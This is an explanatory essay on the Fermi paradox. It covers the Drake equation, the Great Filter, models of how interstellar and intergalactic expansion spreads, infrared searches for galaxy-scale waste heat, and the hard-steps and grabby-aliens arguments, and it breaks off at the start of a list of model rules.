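# Would an expanding civilisation find other worlds inhabited or ruined? The Fermi question

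## What is the question, and where does the Fermi paradox come in?

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where intelligent life could have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. Most discussion of it concerns visitors who might have come to Earth and apparently have not. The same evidence bears on what travellers from Earth, or from anywhere else, would find if they set out and kept going. An expanding civilisation is one that keeps settling new star systems or galaxies, whether its members are biological or machines, and its frontier is the moving outer edge of the region it has reached. Whoever arrives at a new star system with the frontier will find one of five things:

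- an empty world, where life never began
- a living world, with life but no technological civilisation
- a quiet civilisation, which has technology but does not spread far, does not last, or does not visibly change its surroundings
- a ruined world, whose life or civilisation was destroyed before the frontier came
- the territory of another expanding civilisation

The numbers of worlds with life, with living civilisations and with ruins need separate estimates because they depend on different unknowns. Life might start easily but almost never produce anyone who builds a radio, in which case living worlds are common and civilisations, dead or alive, are rare. Or civilisations might be common but short-lived, so that ruined worlds outnumber inhabited ones. Expansion complicates the count because one civilisation can occupy billions of worlds where it did not arise. The chance of encountering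 an expanding civilisation depends more on how much space it has taken than on how many such civilisations began.

### How the paradox arose

Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, traces the paradox to 1686, when the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle published a dialogue in which a marchioness objects that people living on the Moon would already have come here. The name comes from a lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, at which the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, a Los Alamos report of 1985, printed letters from Fermi's three surviving companions at the lunch, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Each worded the question slightly differently, and only York remembered much of an argument. In York's account, Fermi estimated the chances of earthlike planets, life, humans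 and lasting high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. York thought Fermi then suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. York was hazy about these last remarks and told Jones to discount them.

Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects to the label. Gray argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never the existence of extraterrestrials, that the phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, and that credit for the argument belongs to the astrophysicist Michael Hart. Gray is right that Hart published the argument first. The case about Fermi is weaker, because Gray quotes the explanations York was hazy about but leaves out the sentence just before them, which says that visits ought to have happened.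 That sentence already contains the tension, though it rests on one person's memory after 34 years. In any case, the history of the name has no bearing on whether the problem is real, as Ćirković (2016) replied to Gray in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*.

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the fact that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups: space travel might be infeasible, extraterrestrials might choose not to come, they might not have had time, or they might have come and gone. Hart thought nuclear fuel made travel feasible. He calculated that if ships moved at a tenth of the speed of light and each colony sent out its own, they would cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years, or about twice that with pauses between voyages.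 The Galaxy is some ten billion years old, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if a civilisation had started expanding but not yet reached us.

Hart replied that an explanation based on choice must hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history. A species devoted to spiritual contemplation may lose interest in it within a thousand years, and even if it doesn't, other species may never have shared that interest. Hart made the same objection to universal self-destruction and to the zoo hypothesis, on which others deliberately leave Earth alone. He accepted that one or two civilisations might have died in nuclear war, but hardly all of ten thousand. He also predicted that our descendants would probably occupy most of the habitable planets in the Galaxy. They would meet few other civilisations there, possibly none, and any they did meet would never have taken up interstellar travel.

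The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by replacing colonists with self-replicating probes. Each probe would land on an asteroid or moon, mine it, build copies of itself and send them to further stars, where they would do the same. The sender has to build only the first. If every probe makes two successors, 37 rounds of copying yield more than a hundred billion, about one for each star in the Galaxy, so travel time, not manufacturing, soon limits how fast they spread. Tipler estimated that exploring or colonising the Galaxy would take under 300 million years with the rockets of his day, and by 1981, Gray notes, he had concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, describes the first design for such a probe, from the same period. It was a fusion starship carrying a 450-tonne robotic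 factory that would grow to full capacity after landing. Ellery, whose group has 3D-printed electric motors as a step towards such machines, argues that if humans are already developing the technology, other technological species would have done so too.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, they argued that probes of this kind would multiply like a virus, endanger their makers and everyone else, and by now have visibly depleted the Galaxy's raw materials. Since nobody sees this depletion, they concluded that other civilisations must have understood the danger and refrained from building the probes. They reached this result by assuming a much higher rate of copying than Tipler had. Their explanation also falls within Hart's second group, so Hart's objection applies to it, and it fails if even one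 careless civilisation builds the probes. Their worry about control is harder to dismiss, because Tipler's scheme needs machines that, in Gray's words, "follow orders without question or deviation or evolution" for hundreds of millions of years.

Gray points out that Hart and Tipler need several assumptions to infer from the absence of visitors that there are no other technological civilisations in the Galaxy: that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that the Galaxy would then stay settled for millions or billions of years. If any of these fails, the absence of visitors proves much less. The last assumption is easily overlooked, and it matters here because an expanding civilisation that died out would leave its worlds in ruins rather than inhabited.

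### The Drake equation

The usual way to organise the unknowns is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote for a meeting in 1961. It gives N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals we could detect at a given time:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- R\* is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- f_p is the fraction of those stars with planets.
- n_e is the average number of habitable planets around each star that has planets.
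- f_l is the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts.
- f_i is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
- f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology.
- L is the average number of years for which they remain detectable.

The first six factors of the Drake equation multiply to P, the number of civilisations that appear each year. If each lasts L years, their number, N, changes at the rate dN/dt = P − N/L and levels off at N = PL. In the same way, a town with a hundred births a year and lifespans of eighty years settles at eight thousand people.

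Astronomers can now roughly estimate the first three factors, but the others are still guesswork. Prantzos assumes that ten stars form each year, that a tenth of them have a suitable mass and, optimistically, that 13% of those have a continuously habitable planet. This gives about 0.1 new habitable planets a year. If every habitable planet produced a civilisation that stayed detectable for 10,000 years, the Galaxy would hold about a thousand of them at a time. If only one habitable planet in a thousand did, there would be about one. Published estimates of N have ranged from under a hundred to two million.

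The separate factors are more useful to a traveller than the value of N, because each kind of encounter depends on a different set of factors.

| What the frontier finds | Factors that matter most | What the equation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty world | R\*, f_p, n_e and a low f_l | Planets that were never habitable |
| Living world | f_l, with a low f_i or f_c | How long life lasts once it has started |
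| Quiet civilisation | f_i, f_c and a long L | Civilisations that live on undetectably |
| Ruined world | f_i, f_c and a short L | Living worlds that died before intelligence evolved |
| Another expanding civilisation | All of them, as a starting point | The share that expand, when they start and how fast they spread |

Drake's L is the length of a civilisation's detectable phase, and a civilisation that stops broadcasting may still be healthy. Where the phase ends in destruction, a shorter L means more ruined worlds but doesn't change how many civilisations ever arose. The last row shows a larger gap in the equation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of the observable traces that technology might leave, points out that the equation implicitly assumes a civilisation stays on its planet. A civilisation that has spread over many stars, with some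 colonies dying and others changing beyond recognition, no longer has a single lifetime that could be used for L.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson connected these factors to the silence in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine steps from dead matter to an expanding civilisation: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and large-scale colonisation. None of the roughly billion trillion (10²¹) stars in the part of the universe whose past we can see appears to have produced the ninth. At least one step must therefore be very improbable, and Hanson called whatever makes it improbable the Great Filter.

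The silence constrains the steps only jointly. Let *a* be the chance that a star system gets as far as we have, and *b* the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand. The absence of expanding civilisations then implies roughly

10²¹ × *a* × *b* ≲ 1

that is, no more than about one expected case. Suppose *a* were one in a million. A million billion civilisations would have reached our stage, and practically all of them would have failed to go further, which would make our own prospects dismal. If *a* were itself around one in 10²¹, the inequality would leave *b* unconstrained and our future could be wide open. Hence Hanson's conclusion that evidence of life elsewhere would be valuable but probably bad news: the easier the past steps were, the more of the filter lies ahead. He noted that many biologists already expected a large filter in the past, since substantial tool use of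 the human kind evolved only once on Earth. The fact that we got this far is poor evidence that the past steps were easy, because nobody could observe a world where they failed; how much it does tell us is a dispute in its own right.

Much of what an expanding civilisation would find also depends on where the filter is. If it is at the origin of life, most worlds are empty. If it lies between simple cells and tool users, living worlds may be plentiful and civilisations nearly absent. If it comes after our own stage, other civilisations are either quiet or ruined. We can't tell which from the inequality, because *b* is low whether civilisations stay at home or die. Hanson thought staying at home was less likely, because a few dissenters are enough to start an expansion in any society with internal competition, but ours is the only technological society anyone has been able to study.

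### Distances beyond the Galaxy

Hart wrote about one galaxy, but Hanson wrote about all of them, which requires a definition of distance between galaxies. Space is expanding, so two distant galaxies move apart even if neither is travelling through space. Cosmologists therefore often use comoving distance, measured on a grid that stretches with the universe. Galaxies keep nearly fixed positions on this grid, so a frontier's progress can be measured by how much of the grid it has covered.

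The expansion of the universe is also speeding up, which limits how far anything can travel. Galaxies beyond a certain comoving distance recede so fast that nothing leaving Earth now could ever reach them, even at the speed of light. Everything nearer makes up the reachable universe. It is smaller than the universe we can see, because the light now arriving from the most distant visible galaxies left them billions of years ago, when they were much closer. The longer a civilisation waits to set out, the fewer galaxies it can reach. Two expanding civilisations can therefore exist in the same universe and never meet, and a civilisation's expansion may not be visible from Earth yet if it began recently and far away.

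### How much the silence limits each kind of encounter

Astronomers have confirmed no life beyond Earth and no inhabited or ruined worlds. This absence is much stronger evidence against expanding civilisations than against other life, because expanding civilisations would come to us. Hanson argues that we would know if anyone had thoroughly settled Earth, rebuilt most of the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart, and that ordinary physics explains well how our own and other galaxies look. Vidal and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to conclude from this that we are alone, since hardly anyone has searched systematically for probes or traces of visits. Their objection holds for small, discreet visitors, and Hanson also grants that we could miss modest colonies among the asteroids. The objection is much weaker for a civilisation that keeps settling whatever it reaches.

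Quiet civilisations are much easier to miss. According to Gray's tally of radio searches, surveys of much of the sky have covered 0.3 gigahertz of spectrum, and a closer study of 800 stars covered 2 gigahertz. The full window runs from 1 to 10 gigahertz at ground level and up to 60 gigahertz in space. Most surveys observed each position for only minutes. By Prantzos's geometry, typical neighbours in a Galaxy with fewer than a thousand civilisations would be more than 3,000 light-years apart. Such a Galaxy could easily look as silent as ours.

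At Prantzos's optimistic rate of 0.1 habitable planet a year, the Galaxy has produced about a billion such planets over ten billion years. Microbes don't travel between stars or send signals, so the silence would be the same whether Earth were the only one of these planets with microbes or all of them had some. Astronomers know of over 6,000 planets around other stars. The best-known recent claim of life on one of them, based on a possible trace of dimethyl sulfide on K2-18b, remains highly speculative because chemistry without life may also make the gas.

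## How fast could a civilisation spread, and what does an untouched Earth rule out?

Vidal and colleagues calculate that a single long-lived civilisation moving at a tenth of the speed of light, the speed Hart assumed, could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. Anyone who thinks that spacefarers inhabit the Galaxy must explain why their frontier moved thousands of times more slowly, or why it passed through and left Earth alone.

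### Crossing one galaxy

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, examined both explanations with a model of settlement by short hops. Each settled system sends a ship to the unsettled system it can reach soonest, then builds and sends another, and every new settlement does the same. The ships have a limited speed and range, and only some systems are fit to settle. The title refers to Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a planet that looks habitable proves useless to the people who travel there.

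If the stars stood still, a civilisation's spread would depend on how many settleable systems lay within range of its ships. With an average of about four in range, ships could reach nearly all settleable systems by hopping from one to the next. With far fewer, the systems would form isolated clusters and expansion would stall. Near the Sun, a ship with a range of ten light-years could reach roughly ten systems, so about 40% of them would have to be settleable to reach that average.

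But stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and take their settlements with them. A settlement with no neighbour in range only has to wait for one to drift into range. The fastest stars carry the frontier forward at about 100 kilometres a second, which gets it across the Galaxy within 300 million years however slow or short-ranged the ships are. Behind the frontier, settlements multiply by doubling, as Tipler's probes do, and the Galaxy is old enough for them to fill it unless each doubling takes more than 270 million years.

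Slow ships therefore can't explain an untouched Earth. Settlements that die might. In the model a settlement "dies" when it stops being able to send ships, whether its people are extinct, have run out of resources or have permanently lost interest. Deaths and new foundings eventually balance, and the share of settleable systems that are occupied levels off at

settled share = 1 − (time a settlement needs to found another ÷ lifetime of a settlement)

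Suppose a settlement takes 200,000 years to found another when empty systems are plentiful. If settlements last a million years, settlers occupy 80% of the settleable systems at any time. If settlements last 250,000 years, settlers occupy 20%, and if they last less than 200,000 years, the expansion dies out. In this model, a given system has about a 2% chance of going a million years without settlers when 80% of systems are occupied, and a 37% chance when 20% are. Earth could easily have gone that long without settlers. A later traveller through the galaxy with 20% occupied would find about four abandoned worlds for every inhabited one, because settlers would have reached nearly every settleable system at some time and died out there.

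Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 moving systems, which showed that settlements can survive in clusters, an effect the formula doesn't account for. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years but needed 210,000 to found another, so they should all have vanished. But some survived where several settleable systems happened to lie close together and kept resettling one another, with large empty regions between these clusters. In a run where a few such clusters persisted, a system had an 89% chance of going a million years without settlers.

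This breaks Hart's inference that an absence of visitors means an empty Galaxy, but only under rather special conditions. Outside the clusters, a steady state is mostly empty only if settlements last barely longer than they take to reproduce. If they last ten times as long as they take to reproduce, only a tenth of the settleable systems stay empty. The model also gives every settlement the same prospects, though the modellers acknowledge that the fastest expanders would probably dominate. The result also depends on the choice of a million years, which they took from the length of their simulations. They argue that Earth's geology could hide an older visit. If we could rule out settlement over the past ten million years, the 37% chance in the example would fall to about one in 20,000.

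### Gaps for settlers and gaps for machines

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, earlier proposed a different way for a frontier to miss us. He applied percolation theory, which describes how a liquid spreads through a porous material and may either run right through or stop in a closed pocket. In his model, ships have a maximum range, so each colony can reach only a few neighbours, perhaps five. Messages between stars take years, so each colony soon develops its own culture. With probability P it becomes a colonising culture, and otherwise it never colonises.

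Below a critical value of P, every expansion ends enclosed by colonies that don't want to go further. Above it, the expansion continues indefinitely, but such colonies still enclose some pockets that nobody ever enters. Close to the critical value, filled and empty regions can be any size, and Earth could lie in an empty one. Landis's explanation has an advantage over the ones Hart attacked because it doesn't need all civilisations to share a motive.

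In Landis's model, an expansion stays sealed in only if the colonies that stay at home do so forever. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reran the model on a cubic grid with six neighbours per colony and P at one third, the value Landis had used. A shell of colonies that stayed at home enclosed the expansion. When Wiley let colonies die after 20 time steps, colonisers escaped through holes in the shell and filled the grid. Giving each colony a 1% chance per step of changing its mind had the same effect. Moving stars would also break the shell by carrying colonisers past it.

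Gaps are even less likely if the travellers are machines. A settler who wants a pleasant planet may find most systems useless, but a self-replicating probe needs only rock, metal and starlight. Kipping (2026) makes this point against the Aurora effect in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. If nearly every star will do, a probe with a range of ten light-years has about ten targets within reach, more than the four needed to keep a network connected. Machines also take less energy to send than people. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of the speed of light would use about six years' worth of all the energy produced by an economy of 900 billion people spread across the Solar System.

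Landis also relied on cultural drift, but a probe that copies its own design has less room for it. Wiley notes that exploring the Galaxy would take about a hundred billion copies, whereas a human body goes through ten thousand trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. The comparison is loose because the body can detect and kill faulty cells, which would be harder for probes light-years apart. The astrobiologists Chyba and Hand suggested that copying errors could also produce predators that feed on other probes. Wiley replies that predators can't overtake probes already moving away from them at full speed. They could leave a "shadow" of unvisited stars beyond the place where they arose, but probes from another civilisation could fill it from a different direction.

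### From galaxy to galaxy

All of this concerns a single galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation able to spread between stars could also spread between galaxies, because a probe that can stay inert for a long voyage can probably stay inert for a longer one. They calculate what it would take to send probes directly to every galaxy humans could ever reach.

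The basic payload in "Eternity in Six Hours" is a 30-gram self-replicating machine, including the artificial intelligence that runs it. Nobody knows how to make one, but the paper points out that a one-gram acorn builds an oak tree that makes more acorns. The paper's upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design that used much more conventional technology. Most of the launch mass is fuel for stopping at the destination. Electromagnetic guns or lasers near the Sun provide the initial push, so the probe doesn't have to carry fuel for it. The power comes from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors orbiting the Sun, which automated machines build by taking Mercury apart. Early mirrors power the mining of material for later ones, and on the paper's assumptions dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years.

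| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Launch mass with 30 g payload | Galaxies in reach | Time the swarm must run, 30 g payload | Time the swarm must run, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

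(Here *c* is the speed of light. The times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into power and that half of this is lost in launching.)

The six hours in the title are for the fusion case. The result doesn't depend much on miniature machines, since even the 500-tonne payload needs only a few thousand years of sunlight. It depends more on intergalactic dust, which Armstrong and Sandberg name as a weak point along with rocket efficiency. At 0.99c, a grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe. They estimate that about 31 probes must set out for the most distant galaxies for one to survive, and they plan for 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so by their formula ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to several hundred trillion. The same increase would make little difference for galaxies a hundred times nearer.

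If humans could do this, others could have done it already. A civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from any of 2.6 million galaxies. At 0.99c with a start five billion years ago, the number is 388 million. To explain an untouched Earth, a choice to stay at home would have to hold in all of them. Direct launches also weaken the percolation argument, because probes fly straight to their targets and don't have to pass through neighbours who have lost interest. Two or three generations of copies are enough to reach every star, which leaves colonies few opportunities to diverge.

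### How many launches would fill the universe

Kipping asks how rare such launches must be for most of the universe to remain untouched. The model is deliberately bare. It leaves out the assumptions about how intelligence evolves on which Hanson's later "grabby aliens" model depends, and it keeps only three quantities:

- the spawn rate λ, the chance per billion years that a given galaxy launches an expansion that never stops
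- the speed *u* at which the frontier moves through space
- the start time, before which no launches happen

The aim is to find the filled fraction *f*, the share of galaxies that expanding civilisations have taken by today. A galaxy can fill because a civilisation arises there and expands, or because a frontier arrives from elsewhere. Let X be the expected number of such events for a typical galaxy, counting each of them even if the galaxy was already full. Then

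f = 1 − exp(−X)

The exponential is the usual rule for random, independent events. If an average of X raindrops fall on each paving stone, a fraction exp(−X) of the stones stay dry. That is 37% of the stones for X = 1, 5% for X = 3, and about 0.1% for X = 7.

X has two terms:

X = λ(t − t_start) + n λ ∫ V(t′) dt′

The first term counts launches from our galaxy, which is the spawn rate λ times the time elapsed between the start time and the present, t. The second counts arrivals from outside. V(t′) is the volume of a sphere around our galaxy whose radius is the distance a frontier launched at a past moment t′ could have travelled by today. Any launch inside the sphere at that moment would have reached us. The sphere contains nV(t′) galaxies, where n is the number of galaxies per unit of comoving volume, and each has the same spawn rate λ. The integral adds up the launches within these spheres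 over every moment since the start time.

The expansion of the universe enters through the radius of the sphere:

V(t′) = (4π/3) × [∫ u dt″ / a(t″)]³

where the integral runs from t′ to today and *a* is the size of the universe relative to its present size. Galaxies used to be closer together, so *a* was smaller and a frontier of the same speed passed more of them. A galaxy that fills from outside sends out its own frontier, but this never gets ahead of the one that brought it, so the model need not count it again.

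To choose a start time, Kipping uses Kepler-444, a star with five rocky planets that formed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old. Adding the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce a technological species gives a cautious 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Kipping considers 4.5 billion more realistic, since Kepler-444 is unlikely to have the first rocky planets and humans are unlikely to be the fastest case of evolution. These are the launch rates that leave exactly half of all galaxies filled today:

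| Frontier speed | Earliest launches, after the Big Bang | One launch so far per | Or per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 galaxies | 24 quadrillion stars |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies | 100 quadrillion stars |
| Close to c | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies | 100 quintillion stars |

The thousandfold jump in the last row comes from the cube in the formula for V, so a frontier ten times as fast sweeps out a thousand times the volume.

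### Why the universe is usually nearly empty or nearly full

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a universe that doesn't expand. There the formula becomes

X = λT + (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

where T is the time since launches began. Three of the four powers of T come from the growing volume of each sphere, and the fourth comes from the growing number of launches. Following Kipping, let there be one galaxy in every hundred cubic megaparsecs, a megaparsec being 3.26 million light-years. At 0.1c, a frontier covers about 31 megaparsecs in a billion years. Suppose that one galaxy in a million launches an expansion every billion years. The second term is then about 0.0003 × T⁴, with T in billions of years.

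| Billions of years since launches began | X | Filled fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.39 | 32% |
| 8 | 1.24 | 71% |
| 10 | 3.02 | 95% |
| 12 | 6.26 | 99.8% |

Hardly anything seems to happen for the first four billion years, but after ten billion years only 5% of galaxies are left. Arrivals from outside cause almost all of this decline, and the galaxies' own launches contribute just 0.00001 to X by then.

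The share of galaxies filled changes more sharply with the spawn rate than with time. If T stays at ten billion years, a rate a hundred times lower fills 3% of galaxies, and one ten times lower fills 26%. A rate ten times higher leaves only about one galaxy in ten trillion unfilled. Nobody knows the spawn rate to within many factors of ten, and only a narrow range of possible values produces a partly full universe. In Kipping's full calculation, a tenfold increase in the spawn rate also takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full.

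The static version underestimates the filled fraction because it ignores the time when galaxies were closer together. With the spawn rate from the middle row of Kipping's table, it gives 22% instead of 50%. Assuming a constant spawn rate probably makes the fraction too high. Early launches sweep out the most volume, so if civilisations became more common as planets aged, the same total number of launches would fill less of the universe.

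### Would a filled region have no one like us in it?

Deriving a limit on expanding civilisations from these numbers requires assuming that Earth lies outside the filled part. Kipping assumes that regions taken by an expansion no longer produce observers like us. Those regions may be full of machines or settlers, but young civilisations no longer arise there on their own planets.

This assumption is the most open to attack. In the steady states described by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, a settlement frontier has already crossed the galaxy, but many planets are empty and life can still evolve on them independently. Settlers might also avoid worlds that already have life. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation might send unobtrusive "police probes" to every galaxy just to stop others from seizing it, in which case a filled galaxy could look natural.

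An untouched Earth could be poor evidence that our Galaxy is unfilled, even if filled galaxies rarely produce civilisations like ours. Suppose that 99.9% of galaxies are filled, and that each produces only 1% as many such civilisations as an unfilled galaxy does. For every unfilled galaxy there are 999 filled ones, which together produce about ten times as many civilisations like ours as the unfilled one. Most beings in our position would then live inside somebody's territory without knowing it.

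Hart would reply that every settler with access to Earth must have held back at all times. That is a strong objection to a galaxy of independent colonies, since any of them might change its mind. It is weaker against a single early expansion whose probes all follow one instruction and keep rivals out, but that scenario requires a very specific assumption about what the first arrivals wanted. Kipping's assumption is reasonable for expansions that use whatever they find, and Earth's condition shows that none of these has come here.

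Even then, we can't directly conclude that such expansions are rare. If filled regions contain no observers like us, we would find ourselves outside them however much of the universe is filled. What we can infer from our existence about how often expansions begin depends on disputed rules of anthropic reasoning.

### Looking for galaxies that are already full

Evidence from other galaxies doesn't depend on our own position in this way. A civilisation that captures starlight must eventually release the energy as heat, mostly as infrared light if its equipment is near room temperature. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would therefore be unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Astronomers call a civilisation that uses the energy of a whole galaxy Type III, on the scale Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

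The best-known search is G-HAT, short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies, which uses all-sky maps from the infrared satellite WISE. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) found no galaxy in which technology could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat. According to *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report, the survey covered 100,000 galaxies, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for that share to exceed 50%. The infrared light from those 50 presumably comes from dust warmed by bursts of star formation.

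Radio observations help sort out such cases, because star formation produces infrared and radio emission in a fairly fixed ratio, while waste heat would add only infrared. An unusual ratio is a reason to look again, but it is far from a detection. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) used this test on 93 candidates and concluded that Type III civilisations are very rare or don't exist. In *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, Chen and Garrett (2021) applied a similar search to a newer radio survey and were left with four sources, two of them little studied, which they regard as potential hosts.

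Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, looked at only 129 nearby galaxies but in much more detail. They used brightness measurements in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, to estimate how many stars each galaxy has and how much infrared light its dust and central black hole should produce. Any excess could be waste heat. To test the method, they added simulated swarms to the data in 1,419 cases. In elliptical galaxies they detected about half of the swarms that captured 4–5% of the starlight, while in star-forming spirals the swarms had to capture about 20%. They found no swarms in the real galaxies. From this sample, they concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight.

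These limits don't cover swarms colder than about 100 kelvin (−173 °C), which the search would miss. Curtis and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lacki that looked for the extreme case, galaxies completely enclosed and almost as cold as empty space, and found none among roughly three million. A civilisation might also prefer small stars, which are the most numerous and last longest but give off little of a galaxy's light. It could then occupy most of the systems in a galaxy and barely change the galaxy's brightness.

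The searches are also weaker evidence about the universe as a whole than the number of galaxies suggests, because filled galaxies come in clumps. At Kipping's threshold of one launch per million galaxies, expansions would start about 1.5 billion light-years apart. If we are outside every filled region, our neighbours probably are too, so we should expect to find no swarms in 129 nearby galaxies even if the universe is half full. Faster expansions also give us less time to notice them. A frontier moving at 0.1c from a galaxy 100 million light-years away would arrive 900 million years after the first light from its launch, but at 0.99c the gap would be only about a million years. Searches for waste heat are therefore best at finding slow expansions that use a lot of energy, and they need to reach far beyond our neighbourhood. Curtis and colleagues plan to extend theirs to about ten million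 galaxies that already have infrared measurements. If one galaxy in a million had launched an expansion, a sample that size would include about ten of the galaxies where expansions began.

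## Would a spreading civilisation meet others that are also spreading?

Two expanding civilisations will meet if they start close enough together, in space and in time, for their frontiers to touch before cosmic expansion puts them out of reach. Kipping's model gives the filled fraction for any spawn rate but does not estimate the rate. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to estimate it from the pace of evolution on Earth, the date when humans appeared and the absence of alien territory in the sky. They conclude that expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby aliens", already hold almost half of the universe, and that our descendants, if they expand, will probably meet one within about two billion years.

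### Hard steps

The argument goes back to a coincidence that the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life, although evolution and the burning of the Sun seem unrelated. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), which disagrees with Carter, describes his reasoning. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be an unexplained accident. But if it usually takes far longer, almost every planet fails to produce it, and the rare successes tend to come late because they need most of the time available. Carter preferred this last explanation, which implies at least one hard step, a necessary evolutionary step whose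 expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable.

Suppose that a hard step has a constant chance of 1/*a* per year, and that *a* is much longer than the planet's habitable time T. The chance that the step happens in time is then about T/*a*. If there are two steps and the first happens at time *t*, the second has only T − *t* years left. Adding up the possibilities for every *t* gives

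P₂ ≈ ∫ (1/a₁) × (T − t)/a₂ dt = T² / (2a₁a₂)

where the integral runs from 0 to T. Each further step adds another power of T, so for *n* steps

P_n ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁a₂…a_n)

The chance that a planet completes n hard steps is proportional to Tⁿ, where T is the time it stays habitable. The difficulty of the steps affects only the constant in front of Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance of success, however hard the steps are.

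The same mathematics describes cancer, which develops when one cell acquires several rare mutations, typically six or seven. Any given cell is very unlikely to do so within a lifetime, but a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and around 40% of people develop the disease.

On the few planets where every step succeeds, all possible timetables are about equally likely, so the steps divide the habitable time into *n* + 1 intervals of equal average length, even if one step is a thousand times harder than another. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate *n*. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. Treating each of these as an average interval in a total of 5.4 billion years gives an *n* of 12.5 from the first and 3.9 from the second. They adopt 6 as a cautious middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range,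 after allowing for slow processes that take up time without being hard, steps that may have happened before Earth formed, and the difference between one planet and a whole region of space.

Two intervals from one planet are weak evidence for the number of hard steps, on which much depends, because real intervals vary widely around their average. Even with only two hard steps, life would begin as quickly as it did on Earth on about one in seven of the successful planets.

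### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. If their planets stay habitable for as long as the stars shine, the power law makes those planets far more likely to produce civilisations. With six hard steps, a planet that is habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation as one that is habitable for five billion. If the longer-lived planet does produce one, the chance that it appears in the first five billion years is only one in a million. Most civilisations should therefore arise in the distant future, around small stars.

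Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets stay habitable, then calculated what share of all civilisations would have appeared by today. With six hard steps and some planets that stay habitable for more than a trillion years, the share is below 1%. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, it can be as high as 11%.

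Being among the first 11% is not very surprising, so the puzzle depends on whether life can thrive for a very long time around small stars. It may not, because planets close enough to a small star to be warm tend to keep one face turned towards it, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out such planets only if advanced life has to follow a path much like Earth's. Worlds covered by oceans, for example, would avoid most of these problems. That may be right, but astronomers have not found life on any planet around a small star.

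### A deadline for everyone else

The grabby aliens model explains why we appeared so early in the universe's history. If expanding civilisations take most of the universe within the next several billion years, small stars won't have the trillions of years in which they would otherwise have produced most of the universe's civilisations. A civilisation can then arise independently only before an expanding one reaches its region, and our date is ordinary among those that do.

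The model has four rules:

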